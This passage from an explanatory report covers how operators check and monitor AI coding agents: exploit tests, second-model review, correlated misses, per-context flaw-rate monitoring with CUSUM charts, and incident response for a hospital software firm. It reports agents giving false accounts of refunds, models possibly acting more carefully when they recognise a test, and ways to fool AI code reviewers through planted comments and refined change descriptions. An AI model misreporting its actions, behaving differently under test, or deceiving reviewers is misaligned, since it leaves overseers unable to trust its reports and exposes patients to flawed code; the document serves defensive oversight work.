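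Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build the same web application with two frameworks, then ran 33 fixed exploit tests on the results. Both agents scored 92% to 96% with FastAPI, a Python framework, but only 73% to 75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half of the gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. The comparison was small, but it suggests that an operator may gain more from choosing a framework with safe defaults than from switching between leading agents.

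Exploit tests catch only the attacks that someone thought to write. The hospital software firm should have a test that logs in at one hospital and requests a patient's record from another, one that enters a weight of zero, and one that saves a prescription for a patient called O'Neill. Tests based on the agent's code may repeat the agent's misunderstanding, so the firm should base them on what the software is supposed to do.

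A program that won't start should count as a failure, since it would otherwise appear secure because no attack on it can succeed. Live scanners couldn't reach eight of Andročec's 400 applications because they wouldn't start. The tests also need a sealed environment, because running unfamiliar code can trigger anything malicious inside it.

### Review by a second model

A reviewing model can compare code with what it is meant to do and notice a missing permission check that no scanner has a pattern for. It can also catch many of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 programs they had written themselves, each with a flaw that a mathematical solver had proved. The models recognised 70 of the programs as vulnerable and missed 19 (21%). But every program was flawed, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. An operator also needs to know how often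 the reviewer rejects sound code.

Cloudflare, which runs a global internet network, argues that a general coding agent fills its context after examining a small part of a real repository. A partial review of a large project can look as complete as a full one, so the system in *Project Glasswing*, by the security company HackerOne, rejects any run that hasn't covered enough of the code. HackerOne also keeps a separate record of flaws the model reported and then dismissed, since some may be real.

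A reviewer may also share the coding agent's fault if it reads the same sensitive context. In Booz Allen's audit task, one system prompt told the model that it was reviewing code for a US federal agency. A comparison with a neutral prompt would have shown whether naming the agency made models overlook flaws, but Booz Allen published no scores for the task.

Other kinds of context do influence reviewers. According to the literature review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues influenced all eight models they tested by adding details about the author or a note that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe. These additions mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, not how well they told flawed code from sound code. Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers by repeatedly refining the description attached to a code change.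 *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) points out that an attacker can practise against a publicly visible review configuration, while the reviewer has only one chance to notice the problem.

Thornton found that hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models. The test had only 100 samples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The obvious remedy is to show the reviewer only the code and a specification. Research on an attack called ALIBI, which puts false safety claims in comments, found that separating the code from the comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. The hospital software firm could do it this way:

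1. Before the agent starts, a developer turns the ticket into a short specification without names. It might state that users can open only their own hospital's records, that doses depend on weight in kilograms, and that the form must reject a weight of zero.
2. A script removes comments, licence headers, commit messages and the agent's own summary, and replaces client names that appear inside the code.
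3. The reviewer receives the changed code, the surrounding code it relies on and the specification.
4. The reviewer gives its verdict before seeing any scanner results, because models tend to defer to static analysis, as *Trusting the Tool* found.

Comments sometimes contain facts the reviewer needs, such as the unit of a measurement, so the developer has to put those facts in the specification. Removing context also doesn't help the reviewer catch flaws it would overlook in any context.

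Using a different model for the review should help catch errors that the agent's own model would miss, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different providers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend. Neither result comes from code review, so the overlap there could be larger or smaller.

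*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to be a different model and have an external specification. Without the specification, even an unrelated model can only check code against code, not against what the operator wanted. The coding agent shouldn't write that specification. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) makes the same point about security hints: a model can't warn itself about a vulnerability it doesn't recognize.

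### Two checks in sequence

Suppose the firm's agent writes 1,000 programs and 200 of them are flawed. The exploit tests miss 30% of flawed programs and the reviewing model misses 20%. The firm releases a program only if it passes both. How many flawed programs get through depends on whether the two checks miss the same ones:

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | 200 | 200 |
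| Missed by the exploit tests | 60 | 60 |
| Share of those 60 that the reviewer also misses | 20% | 50% |
| Flawed programs released | 12 | 30 |

The reviewer is equally good overall in both columns, with 40 misses out of 200. In the correlated case, however, 30 of its 40 misses are programs that the exploit tests had missed too. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of flawed programs that gets past both checks is:

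*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With ρ = 0, this gives 6%, or 12 programs. With ρ of about 0.49, it gives 15%, or 30 programs. In the worst case, the tests catch nothing that the reviewer misses, and 40 flawed programs get through.

The three screens in *Hidden in the Comments* overlapped somewhat in what they missed. Together they missed 21.6% of the flawed programs, compared with the roughly 15.5% expected if their misses had been independent (0.786 × 0.679 × 0.290). Two AI judges may overlap more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that running two kinds of AI judge in sequence gained little because they made mistakes in the same places.

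An operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on programs with known flaws and counting the flaws that both miss. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used real vulnerabilities that a security engineer had manually confirmed, and the hospital software firm could collect similar cases from its own history. It should run some of them with the military hospital's name in the code, because if the name affects both the agent and the reviewer, the reviewer will be least reliable when the agent's work is worst.

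Adding checks also adds false alarms. If the tests wrongly stop 2% of the 800 sound programs and the reviewer wrongly stops 10%, with independent errors, developers will have to examine about 94 sound programs.

### Review by a person

People are the most expensive reviewers, but they can notice that the specification is wrong. A pharmacist may see that the specified formula gives an unsafe dose for newborns, even though the code follows it exactly. A developer can also ask why the agent added five libraries to fix one form.

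People miss flaws in code that looks well written, and agents produce so much output that it is difficult to read carefully. Andročec and *Hidden in the Comments* both cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents. It recommends that several agents, ideally based on different models, agree before a change goes through. It also concedes that a model may silently approve code that a human reviewer would admit to being unsure about, overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write, or be manipulated by hostile text in the code. If the agents tend to miss the same problems, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

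The paper's approach may be good enough for low-risk changes, but the firm should still have a person read the code for dose calculations, logins and access to patient records. That person should read it before the agent's summary, since R1 described its flawed PayPal program as following best practices. They should also check every newly added library.

### Agents that do not write code

An agent that issues refunds or books appointments produces actions instead of programs, but ordinary software can check many of these actions before they take effect. For example, it can check that a refund doesn't exceed the price the customer paid, that a patient number belongs to the hospital that sent the request, and that the recipient of an email is in the address book.

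After a run, the operator can check the agent's report against the records. If the agent reports 12 refunds totalling $600, the payment system should show the same. The operator can also compare the report with the messages the agent sent, which would have exposed the false statement in Baek and colleagues' refund case. Anyone approving an irreversible action should see the exact recipient, amount and text, not the agent's description.

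These checks catch actions that break a rule or don't match a record. They may miss an agent that refuses slightly more refunds when a customer's profile mentions a health condition, because each refusal could be defensible on its own.

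## Monitoring performance by context after deployment

A context group is the set of runs that share one kind of sensitive context, such as a military hospital's name. The operator measures each group separately from the rest. Comparing a few hundred refund requests that mention a health condition with other refund requests could reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single refusal.

Operators need to monitor performance by context even after careful testing, because a paired test covers one model, one set of tools and a short list of contexts, and all three can change after launch. Official guidance gives little help with the method. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Participants complained that they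 had no trusted standards for monitoring, often didn't know what to measure, and lacked baselines and thresholds for taking action. The paper only catalogues problems, so operators still have to work out their own procedure.

### What to record for each run

| Record | What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Context group | A code for each kind of sensitive context, and where it appeared | Comparing groups |
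| Task | Type of task, ticket number, version of the code | Allowing for harder work; finding the output again |
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered, at every step | Spotting fallbacks and provider updates |
| Ending | Stop reason, refusal category, timeouts, empty replies | Counting runs that produced nothing to grade |
| Tools | Versions, failed calls, calls the software couldn't parse | Spotting changed or broken tools |
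| Output checks | Each check's verdict and version, including passes | Measuring the flaw rate |
| Human corrections | What a developer changed, rejected or later reversed | Finding flaws that the checks missed |
| Length | Steps, tokens, running time | Comparing runs of similar length |

Standard logging software can supply much of this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, along with finish reasons, errors and token counts. It has no fields for context groups, output checks or human corrections, so the operator has to add those. The field names may change, because the April 2026 version was still in development and OpenTelemetry has since moved the definitions to a separate repository.

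Refusals are easy to miscount. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* says that every result message in the company's kit for building agents includes a stop reason, whether the run succeeded or failed. The reason "refusal" can mean that a classifier blocked the request or that the model itself refused, so the operator should also save the category, which identifies the classifier. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to *Handle streaming refusals*, so a poorly written program could record the refusal as an agent waiting for its next job.

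Fallbacks cause a similar problem. Anthropic marks the response in which a switch happens, but not the later ones that come straight from the fallback model. If one block affects the next thirty steps, a program that counts markers will find only one. The program should instead check which model answered each step.

Human corrections can also mislead because a developer who knows that some code is for a military hospital may read it more carefully and find more flaws. The hospital software firm should have a reviewer who doesn't know the client check a random sample from every group. When someone finds a flaw months later, the firm should add it to the record of the run that produced it.

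### Labelling groups without storing the text

A monitoring system that stores every sensitive passage would create a new place for secrets to leak from. The firm can avoid this by having its input screen write labels:

1. When a document enters the context, the screen checks it against the client names and topics in the input register.
2. If it finds a match, it adds a code such as G07 to the run record, with the source and the step. It doesn't save the matching words.
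3. A separate table, which only two or three people can open, links G07 to the military hospital.

The screen should label each run for sensitive material before anyone knows how the run turned out, because people who label runs afterwards will look harder for a sensitive name in the bad ones.

For short names such as a hospital's, a random code is better than a hash (a fixed string computed from the text), because anyone with a list of hospitals can compute the hash of every name and find the match. Anthropic uses a hash to remember which conversations have fallen back to another model, which is safer because nobody can list all possible conversations.

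Exact run times can reveal what even a random code stands for. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help a third party identify users. If the military hospital sends two tickets a week, anyone who knows when it sent them could match those times to the runs and work out what G07 means. The monitoring table should therefore give the week of each run rather than the exact time.

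The firm may still need full prompts and tool calls to investigate a failure, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording them. OpenTelemetry omits message text unless the operator opts in, and warns that this text is likely to contain personal information. A sensible compromise is to keep the full logs in a separate store that few people can read, with a set deletion date. For most purposes, though, a ticket number and a code version are enough to find the material again in systems that already restrict access to it.

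Wrongly flagged runs can hide most of a real difference between contexts. In the earlier screening example, only about 19% of the alarms were correct. If the firm put every flagged run into a context group, a true rise of 8.2 percentage points would appear as only about 1.6, and the firm would need about 5,000 runs to detect it. Missed runs distort the measurement much less, as long as the screen doesn't systematically miss the worst ones. They make the group smaller but barely affect the much larger set outside it.

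### Why the overall rate hides the problem

Suppose the firm's agent handles 10,000 tasks a week for all its clients, and 100 of them involve the military hospital. The flaw rate is usually 19%, but it rises to 27.2% for the military hospital, as in CrowdStrike's example.

The overall rate rises from 19% to 19.08%, which adds about eight flawed programs to a weekly total of 1,900. Chance typically moves that total by about 39 in either direction. Even with a full year of data, the firm would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise by monitoring the overall rate.

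Measured alone, the group reveals the problem much sooner. If the firm knows the normal rate *p*₀ from thousands of earlier runs, it only has to estimate the new rate *p*₁. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of runs required is:

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The result is about 194 runs, or two weeks of the hospital's work. The pre-deployment test needed 414 runs in each arm because it had to estimate both rates.

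The saving depends on having the right baseline. The group's own history is best, but 200 past runs would leave a margin of error of more than five percentage points. The rate for a larger set of similar tasks from other clients is more precise, though it could be slightly wrong for this hospital. The firm can use the larger set at first and move to the group's own history as it grows.

It also takes longer if the firm relies on automatic checks, because they make mistakes. If the exploit tests miss 30% of flawed programs and wrongly stop 2% of sound ones, the measured rates will be 14.9% and 20.5%. The firm then needs about 350 runs, or three and a half weeks.

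Refusals and fallbacks are much easier to monitor because they are normally rare. If 0.5% of runs usually end in a block, three or more blocks in a group's first 20 runs would happen by chance only about once in 7,500 such batches, so the firm can investigate on the first day.

### Groups that are too small

Many context groups will have far fewer than 100 tasks a week.

| Tasks per week | Time to reach 194 runs | Reasonable approach |
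|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 weeks | Measure the group alone |
| 20 | 10 weeks | Use a longer window, or pool it with similar groups |
| 2 | Almost 2 years | Schedule paired tests |

A longer window requires no extra resources, but the provider may well replace the model during those ten weeks. The result would then be an average of the performance of two models, one of which the firm no longer uses.

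Pooling works if the groups share the same problem. Suppose the firm combines five government clients with equal numbers of tasks. If the flaw rate rises to 27.2% for all five, 194 runs in total are enough to detect it. If it rises only for the military hospital, the pooled rate rises by only 1.6 points and the firm needs about 4,600 runs. Roughly 920 of those would be the hospital's, nearly five times as many as the firm would need if it measured the hospital alone. The firm should pool groups only when it has a reason to expect the same effect in each, such as similar results in the original paired test.

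For the rarest groups, the firm can generate data by repeating the paired test on a schedule. Under the assumptions used earlier, a test with 100 tasks and four repeats per arm has about an 86% chance of detecting the rise. Spreading the test over four weeks requires 200 runs a week, equal to 2% of the agent's ordinary workload.

The firm should keep some of the test tasks the same so that it can compare results from month to month. It should replace the others with recent tickets, because the agent's real work will gradually change. Scheduled tests can't replace monitoring of real runs, since a model may recognise a test and act more carefully.

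### Setting the alarm

Running a weekly significance test on each of 20 groups at the 5% level would give about one false alarm a week, and people would soon stop investigating the alarms.

A control chart, which factories use to watch for defects, sets a much stricter limit. The firm plots each group's weekly flaw rate and acts when a point is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. For 100 runs with a 19% baseline, the limit is 30.8%, so 31 flawed programs would trigger an alarm. A group with no real change triggers one in about 0.27% of weeks, so with 20 such groups the firm would get about three false alarms a year.

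The chart is slow to detect a moderate rise because it treats each week separately. If the true rate rises to 27.2%, the chance of an alarm each week is about 23%, and the average wait for one is more than four weeks.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a sequential test that carries evidence forward from one run to the next. Each group starts with a score of zero, and the firm updates the score after every run:

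*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *w*)

Here *w* is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) for a flawed program and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) for a sound one. With *p*₀ at 19% and *p*₁ at 27.2%, a flawed program adds 0.359 to the score and a sound one subtracts 0.107. The score keeps falling back towards zero in normal conditions, but tends to climb if the flaw rate rises.

With an alarm threshold of 6.4, the CUSUM has roughly the same false-alarm rate as the weekly chart, but it detects the rise after an average of about 280 runs, or just under three weeks. Raising the threshold to 7.4 reduces false alarms across all 20 groups from about three a year to one, and adds only about half a week to the average delay. For most operators, having fewer false alarms is worth the longer delay. For dose calculations, the firm might keep the lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

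The firm should count repeated attempts at the same ticket only once, or a single difficult bug could set off the alarm.

### Separating context from other causes

Even a real increase in flaws may have nothing to do with the sensitive context. The records should show which explanation is most likely:

| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every group gets worse on the same day | Provider update, changed tool or changed output check | Version records; the fixed test tasks |
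| One group gets worse on the same types of task | Sensitive context | A new paired test |
| One group gets worse only in the overall average | More difficult tasks | Flaw rates for each type of task |
| One group's runs move to another model | The provider's classifiers | Refusal categories and what the agent had read |
| Long runs do worse in every group | Number of steps | Results for runs of similar length |

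A change in the mix of tasks can look like a context effect. Suppose 30% of the agent's login programs have a flaw, compared with 10% of its display changes, whoever the client is. If 45% of the military hospital's tasks involve logins and the rest are display changes, its flaw rate will be 19%. If a security project raises the share of login tasks to 86%, the flaw rate will rise to 27.2%, even though the agent is working as well as before. The firm should therefore compare flaw rates within each type of task.

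A provider update needs more care because it can affect every group, and one group especially. If the flaw rate rises by three points elsewhere and by eleven for the military hospital, the firm has both a general problem and one specific to the hospital. If the two sets of tasks are similar, the firm can subtract the general rise to estimate that eight points are specific to the hospital.

Longer runs also tend to fail more often. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks of different lengths. In the task most like an agent's work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but with 16 links none succeeded more than a third of the time. Each rate is probably based on only 15 runs, since the published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, but the drop is much too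 large to be due to chance.

Compounding errors explain much of the drop in success on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 16 steps without an error only 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). A curve of this kind fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task.

Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the length of the context caused the problem. The models tracked account balances, followed a changing variable or edited a string, with up to 32 operations. In one version, they received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In another, they kept only the current state and the most recent turns. In the last, they received all the instructions at once.

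Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with everything in one prompt. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The experiment suggests that cutting the history is a poor remedy, but it can't show that length is harmless, because the shortened version removed information as well as text. No version added irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations the same. When Hadeliya and colleagues added irrelevant text, their models performed worse.

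Accuracy at each step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. One wrong balance makes the following balances wrong even if the model does the rest of the arithmetic correctly, so later steps aren't necessarily harder. Operators therefore have reason to check intermediate results, for example by running the tests after each edit, rather than waiting for the finished program.

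The models were small or from 2024 and 2025, and current coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, so the firm shouldn't expect its agent to collapse after 16 steps. It should still compare runs with similar numbers of steps. In 21% of Mittal's runs, the model produced at least one turn that the software couldn't parse, and this was more common in longer tasks. Such errors are a useful early warning because an operator can count them without knowing the right answer.

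The context can also make runs longer. If the agent retries a blocked request five times, those extra steps are part of the harm, and comparing only runs of equal length would hide them. The firm should look at the results with and without adjusting for length.

### Responding to an alarm

The operator should decide in advance how to respond to an anomaly. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that the plan was unclear once someone had detected one. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, agreed criteria for severity, and regular drills. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises preparing a decision tree that covers what an organisation can isolate without breaking its service and what harm doing nothing would cause.

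For the hospital software firm, the response could have six steps.

If the alarm concerns dose calculations or logins, the firm should protect the clients by immediately giving the group's tasks to developers, or to another model that has passed the same paired test. Display changes can continue with extra review. Waiting for proof would take weeks, and holding 100 tasks a week is a modest burden.

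The firm should save the prompts, model names, tool versions and code before anyone changes them, then read some of the programs marked as flawed. A new version of a scanner may have started to flag harmless code. If so, the firm can end the hold.

The firm should confirm the effect behind an alarm with a paired test. If one group a year develops a real problem and the chart also produces three false alarms, only one alarm in four will be real. The test needs new runs, because the ones that set off the alarm are likely to exaggerate the effect. If the test shows no effect, the firm should recheck the mix of tasks and keep the extra review for a few more weeks, since the test will miss about one in seven real effects of this size.

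After an alarm, the firm should **recheck past output**, starting somewhat before the last time the CUSUM score was at zero, which roughly marks when the problem began. If the alarm came after 280 affected runs, about 76 of the programs from those runs would have had flaws. The two output checks in the earlier example let through between 6% and 15% of flawed programs, so perhaps five to eleven reached the hospital. The same checks would probably miss most of these again, so the firm needs a new kind of test or a person to read the code, starting with the parts that could harm a patient.

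NIST, NSA and CISA list affected parties, the government and the public as separate audiences for reports. If released code has a serious flaw, the firm should tell the hospital first, and it should send the model's provider the paired-test results without any client data. The type of report depends on the failure. If the agent tried on its own to email a patient's record against the firm's rules and the software blocked it, that could count as a "near-miss" under the October practices. If the agent followed planted instructions, the action would count as instructed under those practices, and the firm should handle it as an ordinary security incident. A rise in coding flaws fits neither definition, so the firm's own policy has to require a report.

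Whatever the firm changes, the new arrangement has to pass the original rule on fresh tasks before the agent resumes work. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October practices also call for executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. At this firm, the person responsible for patient safety should approve the restart. The agent can begin with display changes while a developer reads every program, and the group's score restarts from zero.

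The firm should test its monitoring and response before a real problem arises. It could add an invented group with a 27.2% flaw rate to a copy of its records, then see how long the alarm takes to go off and whether anyone acts on it.
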